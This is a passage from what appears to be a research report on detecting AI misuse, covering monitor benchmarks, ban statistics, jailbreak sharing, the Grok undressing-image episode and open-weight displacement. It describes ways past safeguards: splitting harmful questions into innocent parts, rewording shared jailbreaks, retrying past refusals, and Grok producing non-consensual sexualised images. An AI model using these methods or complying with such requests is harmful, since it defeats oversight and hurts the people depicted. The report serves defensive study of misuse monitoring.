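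For biological weapons, the number of attackers also matters. If 200 groups tried independently and each had a 0.6% chance of escaping, there would be a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. Greenblatt proposes that the provider shut the service or strengthen its monitoring once more than three FBI investigations are open. Containing spread is less demanding, because a few missed users need not start an outbreak if each produces fewer than one new carrier on average.

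### Harm split into innocent-looking steps

A monitor that checks messages one at a time may miss a harmful project if each request looks innocent. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who use AI to get a remote job under a false identity. These people might ask for a cover letter in one conversation and help with interview questions in another, as millions of honest applicants do.

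Brown and colleagues studied such cases by compiling difficult biology questions that well-guarded models usually refuse to answer. When they asked GPT-5 directly, it answered only about 1% of the questions correctly. When a weaker model split each question into parts and combined GPT-5's answers, the figure rose to 51%. Refusals alone therefore did not prevent this kind of misuse, which leaves the question of whether a monitor could detect it.

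Monitors were measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A standard classifier that saw one prompt at a time reached only 0.60 on the split-up questions. Training it on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76.

Brown and colleagues then gave the monitor a memory for each user. The system kept up to 30 of the most suspicious-looking prompts from a history of 10 to 400, and a model judged them together. AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger model as judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the specially trained smaller one, so memory helped more when the judge was better at relating the prompts to one another. False alarms increased when harmful prompts made up a small share of the user's history, and the memory only partly solved this.

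The memory also works only if the provider can tell which requests come from the same person. Someone who divides a project among several accounts leaves only part of the evidence in each. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), malicious users may also turn to different AI models at different points in an operation. If those models belong to different companies, each company may have too little evidence to detect the person, even when their combined evidence would be enough.

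Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, asked whether and when monitors detect harm. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, including harmful tasks split into steps, comparable harmless tasks and cases in which the agent refused. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and passes the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor's first flag counts as well timed if it comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the attacker's goal, or from message 25 to message 68 in this case.

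They tested 17 monitor set-ups. The table gives results for four of them on split-up tasks. The threshold for each measure was chosen so that the monitor flags at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor sees and judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message only; its action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation; overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
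| Whole conversation; agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Selected quotations from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The best monitors flagged over 90% of harmful transcripts, but even the best-timed one placed its first flag correctly in only half of them. Most of the badly timed flags were too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and that in one case nothing harmful had happened yet.

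Early flags are a problem for a provider that wants to interrupt an agent at the right moment, but less of a problem for containment, since an early ban prevents more spread than a late one. However, reviewers have less evidence early on. A reviewer who sees only the preparation may reasonably dismiss the flag, and banning people at that stage would exclude many legitimate users. OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge user about eight months before the killings, but its reviewers did not see enough to justify calling the police.

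When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts with most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did no harm. A provider that wants to find dangerous users might disagree, since a refused request can reveal as much about the user as a successful one. Greenblatt's plan would ban people for attempted jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

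The benchmark also includes attacks in which the harmful instruction comes from a document or website the agent reads. The monitor that judged overall intent did little better than guessing on these (AUC 0.52), while the one that judged the agent's latest action reached 0.99. The user is usually a victim in such attacks, so a provider that bans accounts automatically could punish the wrong person.

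These results are probably optimistic. One AI model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools they used, and nobody in the main tests was trying to evade the monitors. Pramod and colleagues also set the thresholds on the same harmless transcripts they used to measure false alarms. When they set the thresholds on separate data, the share of well-timed flags on split-up tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

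### Rare misuse and false alarms

No large provider could review 10% of its harmless traffic. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% (the fraction of harmless conversations it flags) would flag 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it would flag about a million harmless conversations.

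If each flag takes five minutes to review, 10,090 flags take about 840 hours. Providers can reduce this work by checking conversations in stages. Suppose a slower, more expensive monitor examines only the flagged conversations, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It would send reviewers 81 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones, so about 45% of the remaining flags would be correct, but combined recall would fall from 90% to 81%. This calculation optimistically assumes that the second monitor is no more likely to flag the harmless conversations flagged by the first than it is to flag other harmless ones.

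Restricting access helps for the same reason. If the 100 harmful conversations took place on a specialised service with 100,000 conversations in total, the first monitor would produce 90 correct flags and only about 100 false ones. This is one advantage of a separate biology service, where human experts can read a much larger share of suspicious queries.

Each additional conversation also gives the monitor another chance to flag an innocent user. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per conversation, someone who has 1,000 harmless conversations has a 63% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. In practice they probably are not, since a toxicologist may trigger the monitor every week while most people never do. A provider that banned everyone after one automated flag would lose many of its most active customers, so it needs human review or further evidence before banning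 a user.

A stricter threshold may be a better compromise when misusers are persistent. Suppose it lowers recall to 20% and the false-positive rate to 0.001%. The monitor then flags 20 of the 100 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones. It misses four harmful conversations in five, so someone who needs only one will usually go undetected, but it still catches 89% of detectable users who have ten.

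### What providers disclose

Providers publish some figures on how many users they catch. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The earlier figures in the table come from Anthropic's February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 updates.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
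|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

We can't calculate recall from these counts because we don't know how many accounts misused the service, including those Anthropic missed. The same number of bans could result from catching nearly all of a small group of misusers or a small part of a large one. The rise in 2026 may reflect more misuse, better detection, more users or stricter enforcement.

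The bans also cover more than harmful use. Anthropic's recent updates include accounts that broke its terms of service or its rules on which countries may use Claude. One user could also be behind many bans. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that malicious users register accounts automatically and cycle through them to get around usage limits.

Appeals don't reveal the false-positive rate either. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 0.4% of the total, but most banned users never appealed. Some of them may have been innocent and opened another account or switched to a competitor instead. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%, which suggests that more of the contested bans were mistakes, although Anthropic may also have become more willing to reverse them.

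Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to prepare attacks, such as by writing malware. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. But Anthropic included only accounts it had enough detail on, which make up less than 0.1% of its bans in that period. The rise may therefore reflect changes in which cases it could document, as well as changes in what attackers do.

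Threat reports describe individual operations in depth. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. In one case, a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations used AI agents to monitor whether security products had detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until they no longer did. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones. These examples show that its investigators can uncover sophisticated operations, but not what proportion they uncover.

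In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole access keys, which software uses to connect to an AI service, and used one for about three weeks to attack more organisations. This weakens the argument for identity checks, because a stolen key belongs to a legitimate customer. Cancelling the key interrupts the attack but does not identify the attacker, who may have other keys.

OpenAI's reports are also collections of cases. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, both probably run from China, that wrote social media posts about data centres and American trade policy. OpenAI linked one group to a wider network of fake profiles by matching the text and images the accounts generated to posts on X. It banned both groups but does not say how many accounts they included. Most of the posts attracted little or no attention, so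 a successful ban does not necessarily show that the provider prevented much harm.

Even with a complete list of misusers, a provider could not tell whether misuse was above the outbreak threshold, because the list would not include who had learned from whom. Anthropic first documented one method of running automated cyberattacks in November 2025, in a suspected state-sponsored campaign, and reports that the method has since appeared in every class of attacker it investigated. The attackers might have learned it from one another, downloaded the same public software, or had the same idea independently. Estimating K_UU would require evidence about their contacts, including contacts between people nobody has caught.

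### Estimating unseen misuse

Providers can estimate how much misuse goes unflagged by reviewing a random sample of conversations. Redwood Research suggests adding some random checks to the targeted ones. But when misuse is rare, the sample has to be very large. If 100 conversations in 10 million are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. Finding none would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 10,000, so there could still be about 3,000 harmful conversations in the 10 million, thirty times the true number.

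Another way is to compare two monitors, a method that biologists use to count wild animals by catching, marking and releasing them. Suppose the first monitor flags 60 users, the second flags 50, and 30 users are on both lists. The first monitor has then flagged 30 of the second monitor's 50 users, or 60%. If it flags the same share of all misusers, its 60 users are 60% of the total, so there are 100 misusers. The two monitors have flagged 80 different people, which leaves an estimated 20 whom neither has found. In general,

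estimated total = (number flagged by the first × number flagged by the second) / number flagged by both.

The estimate leaves out anyone whom neither monitor can detect. If another 100 misusers can never trigger either monitor, the lists still contain 60 and 50 names with 30 in common, so the formula still gives 100, although the true total is 200.

The formula can also be badly wrong when everyone is detectable in principle. If each monitor has an 80% chance of flagging each of 50 careless misusers and a 10% chance of flagging each of 200 careful ones, it flags 60 people on average, 40 careless and 20 careful. About 34 people are on both lists, nearly all of them careless. The formula then gives 106 misusers, while the true number is 250. The estimate is too low because the same people are easy for both monitors to catch, even though each monitor's chance of flagging a given person doesn't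 depend on whether the other has flagged them.

Two classifiers that read the same messages are likely to share this weakness, so the second list should come from a different kind of source. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) distinguishes detection by the company's own systems from reports by users, and both OpenAI and Anthropic receive leads from other organisations. A provider could publish how many of the accounts in those leads it had already flagged. This would give a rough measure of recall, though only for the kinds of misuse that outsiders notice.

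Some outside evidence cannot be used in the calculation. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a program that criminals had written to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a widely used system administration tool. It concluded from features of the code that they had used AI, but probably not Gemini. They may have used another company's service or a model on their own computers. Unless investigators can connect the program to an account, they cannot tell whether any provider had already flagged the people who wrote it.

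## Shared jailbreaks and sexual deepfakes: does misuse spread between users?

Banning a user prevents others from taking up misuse only if they would have learned it from that user. If everyone who misused AI got the idea independently, all new misuse would be inflow and there would be no outbreak to contain.

Two cases provide evidence on how much users learn from one another. In the first, people posted jailbreaks on forums and websites. In the second, users of the social network X publicly asked Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs. In this section, a carrier is a user who misuses AI in one of these ways and lets others see how.

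### Jailbreaks posted online in 2023

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites and two public datasets. People had shared these prompts between December 2022 and December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year, and 1,405 of them were jailbreaks. Of the jailbreaks, 64% came from Reddit and Discord, and 29% came from one website, FlowGPT. From September 2023, most new jailbreaks appeared on websites.

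The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, and no small group wrote most of them. About 45% came from the 632 accounts that shared only one each. Another 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine each, or about 18% of the total. Banning those 28 at the start would have left more than four fifths of the jailbreaks online, unless other users had copied theirs. The most prolific user shared 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

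To see how jailbreaks spread, Shen and colleagues sorted them into 131 groups by similarity of wording. About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts each. On average, these small groups appeared in two places, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger groups averaged seven places, 24 accounts and 208 days. The earliest and most widespread group first appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, reached other forums and Discord about a month later, and stopped spreading after October. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on the jailbreaks that work, while the rest soon disappear.

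This is good evidence that users copied text from one another. The average jailbreak was about 400 words long, and two people are unlikely to write such similar texts of that length independently. But it's weaker evidence that misuse spread. Someone who already used jailbreaks and switched to a better one was not a new carrier. R counts only people who would not otherwise have become carriers, and we can't identify them from the wording of their prompts.

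Some users also tried to hide their jailbreaks from providers. One group of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the comments, users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. For a provider that monitored only public forums, these users were undetectable carriers who passed a method to other undetectable carriers, so K_UU was above zero. Its size is unknown. A provider that also checked conversations on its own service might have detected some of these users.

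Providers can respond by fixing the model instead of banning users. A fix affects everyone who has the prompt, so it can reduce K_UU. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than a tenth of the time. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised the success rate from 48% to 86%. The update therefore stopped many people who could only copy and paste jailbreaks, but not those who could rewrite them.

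### Jailbreaks since then

Models and safeguards have changed a lot since 2023, but people still find jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in some of the most advanced models. Research by one of the two writers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested, by combining simple public techniques. If finding one is that easy, inflow may be high. Two users with similar jailbreaks may also have built them separately from the same public parts, so similarity is weaker evidence of copying here than it was for long blocks of text.

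They also mention reports that Boko Haram, a terrorist group, trains its members to use jailbreaks. If the reports are accurate, this is a clear case of misuse spreading from person to person. No provider can observe the training, although a provider might still detect the trainees when they use its service.

Much of their article is about researchers who find a jailbreak and want the developer to fix it. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report one, and most of their reporting programmes require researchers to sign a confidentiality agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the developer of Grok) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. Many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead.

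Publishing a jailbreak may prompt a quick fix, but anyone can copy the method until then. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organisation receive reports, alert every affected developer and let the researcher publish after a limited period. This would shorten or remove the time in which a published jailbreak still works. It would not affect people who never meant to report what they found. The article also doesn't count public jailbreaks, so we can't tell from it whether sharing has grown since 2023.

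### The Grok images

In December 2025, xAI added image editing to Grok on X. A user could reply to a photograph with a request, and Grok would post the edited picture in the same thread. Within weeks, many users were asking it to remove people's clothes or replace them with revealing ones.

PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) traces the trend to pictures of famous people. Elon Musk, who owns X, asked Grok to put him in a bikini and publicly approved of the result. Users then made requests about people who were not famous, and some uploaded photographs from elsewhere for Grok to edit. Anyone who read such a thread could see what to ask for and that Grok would do it, so the requests were very easy to copy.

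The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports two of the largest estimates of the number of sexualized images, from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports smaller counts from the researcher Genevieve Oh and from Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content. We calculated the daily rates.

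| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Count | Rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | non-consensual sexualised images in the posts it observed | 31 December | about one a minute | 1,440 |
| Genevieve Oh | sexually suggestive images | 24 hours | about 6,700 | 6,700 |
| New York Times and CCDH | sexualised images of women | nine days | at least 1.8 million | 200,000 |
| CCDH | sexualised images of adults and children | 29 December to 8 January | about 3 million | 273,000 |

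The rates differ partly because the groups counted different things. Copyleaks counted only what it observed and called its figure conservative. CCDH checked a sample of 20,000 images, classed 65% of them as sexualised and applied that share to the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made. Oh's figure of 6,700 a day may also have the wrong unit. IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* gives a peak of more than 6,000 images an hour, which fits the two largest estimates far better.

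The CCDH estimate includes about 23,000 images of children. But as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains, CCDH did not look at the requests, so its total includes both edited photographs of real people and pictures that Grok generated from a description. CCDH also used an AI tool to classify the images. The number of non-consensual images is therefore lower than 3 million, though probably still very large.

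### What happened after the restrictions

On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image functions to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Neither step depended on flagging users.

They did not end the misuse. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. Grok produced an image in about 51,000 of these, and the researchers could analyse 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 in which Grok had probably complied with a user's request for a sexualised image of a real person. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, about 3% of the conversations analysed. In 57 of these, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so they may have consented. The cases continued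 throughout the five weeks, with no single burst.

CCDH's 65% of images and Fontana and colleagues' 3% don't show how much the restrictions reduced misuse, because they measure different things. CCDH counted every image that looked sexualised, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about real people. Fontana and colleagues also have no data from before the restrictions, so they can't say whether misuse fell. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said that the number of images had fallen but that they were still available on X, according to FIPA's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026).

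Misuse was more concentrated than jailbreak sharing. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active made about a fifth of the requests, or roughly 34 each. If X had banned every user immediately after their first confirmed case, it would have prevented the other 687 cases (45%), even if users never copied each other. The 45% is probably an underestimate, because the researchers saw only a sample of conversations and some users who appeared once may have made other requests.

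X could have monitored these requests, since they were public and the company ran the service. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points out that none of X's three annual reports on risks to its users mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Reports from victims had not made up for weak monitoring. In an earlier audit that Fontana and colleagues cite, researchers reported images on X as non-consensual nudity, and the company removed none of them in three weeks, though it promptly removed images reported for copyright infringement.

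Regulators have concentrated on whether the companies met their legal duties. In June, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) found that X and xAI had launched the image tool without proper safeguards and had broken privacy law. The commissioner had no power to order changes. The companies refused to suspend the tool but promised quarterly reports and independent audits on whether their new safeguards work. Those reports could eventually provide the counts over time that researchers lack.

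Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, had reached no finding by mid-October. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect.

### Nudify apps and private use

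Apps and websites that undress people in photographs existed well before Grok could do it. Fontana and colleagues list four steps in using one: find a tool, upload a picture, generate the image in private, and possibly post it elsewhere. On X, a single public request combined these steps. Two people who do the same harm may therefore differ greatly in how many others they teach, because strangers can learn from a public request to Grok but not from someone who uses an app alone and keeps the result.

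App users can still tell their friends. If a pupil shows two classmates an app and both start using it, the pupil has created two new carriers without any outside monitor recording it. The app's operator could see who uses it but has little reason to ban paying customers. If monitoring means only what AI providers and social networks can flag, these users are undetectable, and spread between them is part of K_UU.

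Advertising may matter more than friends in bringing people to nudify services. Fontana and colleagues review two studies, one of 20 nudify websites and one of 29 apps, that describe how operators market and make money from their services. A customer who arrives through an advert counts as inflow rather than spread between users. Requests on forums complicate the count further. On 4chan, an anonymous message board, some people ask for images and others make them, so a person can cause harm without learning the method. Another study in the review found that a new US regulation did not reduce activity on three forums where people make such images.

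The existence of these apps weakens the case that users on X were copying one another. It shows that many people already wanted such images, and some of them would have used Grok as soon as they heard it could edit photographs, even if they had never seen anyone else's request. Some people defended the trend by pointing to the apps, and PetaPixel replied that Grok was far more convenient. That convenience would also have increased use without any copying.

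### Why a rising curve does not prove copying

Suppose 100 people misuse a new feature on the first day, 150 different people on the second, 225 on the third and about 338 on the fourth. One explanation is that each person inspires an average of 1.5 others to do the same the next day and nobody after that, which gives an R of 1.5. Another is that nobody copies anyone. News of the feature reaches a million people on the first day and 50% more each day after that, and one in 10,000 of them misuses it. R is then zero, but the daily counts are the same.

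If a provider banned all 225 people on the third day, before anyone saw what they had done, the first outbreak would end, but in the second case 338 new people would still appear the next day.

The Grok images could fit either explanation or a mixture of both. The requests were public and looked alike, and a famous person had set an example. But the surge in requests also followed the launch of a new feature, and journalists around the world wrote about the surge. A fall after the restrictions would not show whether people had copied each other, because limiting the feature would reduce use either way.

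Even data on who knows whom may not be enough to show that misuse spreads between users, because people choose friends who resemble them. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2011) gives the example of two friends who both jump off a bridge. One may have copied the other, they may have become friends because both enjoy taking risks, or the bridge may have been collapsing. Similarly, two users of X who follow each other may both request sexualised images because one learned from the other, because a shared hostility to women led them to follow each other, or because both read the same article.

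Shalizi and Thomas proved that observational data generally cannot separate influence from similarity if an unrecorded trait affects both whom people connect with and what they do. Knowing who acted first does not solve the problem, since a more impulsive person may act sooner than a similar friend.

Researchers can better separate influence from similarity if they have recorded the relevant traits. *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) studied how a mobile app spread among 27.4 million users of an instant messaging service. People whose friends had the app were much more likely to adopt it. The researchers compared these people with others who had no such friends but whose characteristics and past behaviour made them equally likely to have some. Similarity explained more than half of the apparent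 contagion, and simpler methods had overestimated influence by 300% to 700%.

These percentages come from an ordinary app and may not hold for abuse. But a correction of that size would matter a great deal near the threshold. If similarity between users accounted for half of an apparent R of 1.5, the true R would be 0.75, and every chain would die out without any bans. Matching also corrects only for recorded traits, and a provider is unlikely to have a good measure of its users' hostility to women.

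### What would identify a reproduction number

Neither Shen and colleagues nor Fontana and colleagues estimate R, and a value calculated from the jailbreak groups would be misleading. If each group of similar prompts is a complete chain that began with one account, the average chain has about four accounts, and section one's formula for chain length, 1/(1 − R), gives an R of 0.75. But this formula applies only below the threshold, so it would give a value below 1 even if the true R were higher. The calculation also leaves out everyone who passed a jailbreak on privately, and wrongly counts people who were already using jailbreaks before they posted one. A single post can reach thousands of people, so the average may depend heavily on a few posts.

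Asking new misusers where they learned the method would be more informative. Suppose there are 100 carriers in one generation and 150 in the next, and 60 of the 150 learned from one of the first 100. R is then 60/100, or 0.6, and the other 90 are inflow. In general,

R = (share of new carriers who learned from another carrier) × (growth factor per generation).

Here R is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, the share of misusers who learned from others multiplied by the growth in misuse per generation. Misuse is growing by 50% per generation even though R is well below the threshold of 1, because more and more people start misusing AI without learning from others. If the number of misusers were steady, R would equal the share who had learned from others.

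Banned users might not answer truthfully. Some who named a friend would have started anyway, and counting them would make the estimate too high. To estimate K_UU, researchers would divide the number of undetectable carriers with an undetectable source by the number of undetectable carriers in the previous generation, so they would also need to know how long a generation lasts.

An experiment could separate copying from similarity between users. In a hypothetical example, 100 people post abusive requests to Grok in a week, and X hides the posts from a random half of the million users who would otherwise have seen them. In the half that can see the posts, 90 people make their first such request, compared with 30 in the other half. The two halves are alike in personality and in the news they read, so the posts caused about 60 of the 90 requests. Showing the posts to everyone would have caused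 about 120, or 1.2 new carriers for each original one. Counting every new request as copying would have given 1.8. The 1.2 may be slightly too low, since people who saw the posts might tell others who did not.

Hiding abusive posts is easier to justify than showing them, and ideally X would hide them all. But X may already have data from something close to an experiment. Between 9 and 14 January, paying subscribers could still use Grok's image functions on X while other users could not. If copying mattered, subscribers whose contacts had mostly lost access should have reduced their abusive requests more than subscribers whose contacts had mostly kept it. Both groups could use the same feature and read the same news. They might differ in other ways, but comparing each group with its own earlier behaviour would remove some of those differences.

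Only X has the records to make this comparison. Fontana and colleagues asked the company for data on Grok in late 2025, under a European law that lets researchers request access, and X declined. Even a social network wouldn't know who had started using a nudify app or who had told them about it, so researchers would need the app operators' records and honest answers from their customers.

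## Open-weight models: misuse that no provider can see

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model and run it on a private computer. The user's messages then never reach a provider, so no provider can flag them. In this section, a carrier is a user who misuses AI and spreads the method, and providers cannot detect carriers who run models privately. K_UU is the number of new undetectable carriers that each undetectable carrier produces. Even perfect monitoring of hosted services can contain misuse only if K_UU is below 1. A K_UU below 1 may still not be enough, because someone banned by a provider can download a model and continue the misuse.

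The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that once a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training. AISI's testers didn't need to reverse it when the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of their tasks, because they got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

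### What other people can still see

A website that distributes models can count downloads, but the count reveals little about misuse because most people who download a model are harmless and anyone can pass on a copy. The site can also remove versions modified for abuse, which makes them harder for newcomers to find but does not affect people who already have them.

Other evidence appears when something a private user made reaches someone else. Investigators may find malware on a victim's computer, or a victim may discover a fake image of herself. Such evidence seldom identifies the user or the model, as Google's investigators found with the AI-written attack program described earlier.

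Police can learn more by searching a suspect's computer, which may contain the model, its output and messages to friends. They might then discover who taught whom, which a provider usually can't. But police normally need a reason to suspect someone first, so they tend to begin investigating after the harm is done.

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies rather than running them privately. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Paying a company to host the model is much easier and can be cheap. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19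 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A hosting company could monitor its users' conversations just as OpenAI and Anthropic do, although it may choose not to.

Undetectable use is therefore only part of open-weight use. It includes use by people who have expensive hardware, people who rent computers and install a model themselves, and people who need only a small model. An image model that can undress someone in a photograph, for example, needs far less memory than Kimi K3.

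### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a closed model first matched its score on a combined index of AI tests. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, which uses a different index, had found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026.

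The gap is larger in cybersecurity. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the same model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

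| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December | general ability, US models only | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May | general ability | average of leading models | 4 months |
| AISI, July | cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

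All of these figures compare public models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

A gap of a few months between closed and open-weight models gives defenders some time, but it does not make an open-weight model safe. A misuser only needs a model that is good enough for a particular purpose, and that model stays just as useful for it when closed models improve. The small gap also means that a banned user loses little capability by switching to an open-weight model, provided they can run it.

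### How displacement changes the threshold

Displacement occurs when detected carriers move to channels where monitors can't detect them. To derive its effect from the next-generation matrix, we assume that providers ban every detectable misuser before that person teaches anyone, and that a fraction d of those banned switch to private models and continue their misuse.

Start with one undetectable carrier. This person directly produces K_UU new undetectable carriers and K_DU detectable ones. Providers ban all the detectable ones, but d × K_DU of them reappear as undetectable carriers. Each undetectable carrier therefore leads to a total of

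K_UU + d × K_DU

new undetectable carriers, and perfect detection brings the outbreak below the threshold only if this sum is below 1.

Suppose K_UU is 0.8 and K_DU is 0.5. With perfect detection and no displacement, the reproduction number is 0.8, so every chain dies out. If half of the banned users switch to open-weight models, the reproduction number rises to 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.05, and an outbreak that monitoring could have contained can grow. The critical value of d, the share of banned users who switch, is (1 − K_UU)/K_DU, so in this example an outbreak can grow if more than 40% switch.

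Displacement makes containment harder even below that value. Suppose that providers catch a fraction c of detectable carriers before they spread anything and miss the rest. Each banned user now leads to an average of

e = d × K_DU / (1 − K_UU)

further detectable carriers, through the hidden chain that starts if the user switches. The required fraction rises from 1 − 1/T to

c > (T − 1)/(T − e),

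where T is the type reproduction number from the earlier section on detection. The table uses the same values as above, with K_DD at 1.5 and K_UD at 0.1, which gives a T of 1.75.

| Banned users who switch (d) | Detectable users that providers must catch (c) |
|---|---|
| 0% | above 43% |
| 10% | above 50% |
| 20% | above 60% |
| 30% | above 75% |
| 40% or more | no fraction is enough |

Bans usually still slow the spread. In this example, they lower the spectral radius from about 1.57, its value without any detection, to 1.05. But bans can backfire if people spread misuse more effectively after they move. If K_DD were only 0.5, the spectral radius without bans would be 0.92 and the outbreak would die out. Banning everyone would raise it to 1.05 if half of them switched. Bans might have this effect if banned users who had rarely discussed their methods joined a forum devoted to them.

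The formula assumes that displaced users spread misuse as much as other private users. If they spread half as much, d is effectively halved and the sum in the example falls to 0.925. Even if only 30% switch, but each spreads twice as much as other private users, the effective d is 60% and the sum is 1.1.

### Displacement after police takedowns

Police have often shut down illegal online services, and researchers have studied where the users went. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examined action against booters, websites that charge a few dollars to flood a victim's internet connection with traffic. In December 2022, the FBI seized the domains of 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. Twenty-five returned under new domains, typically within a day. Police seized 11 in a second wave in May 2023, and all came back.

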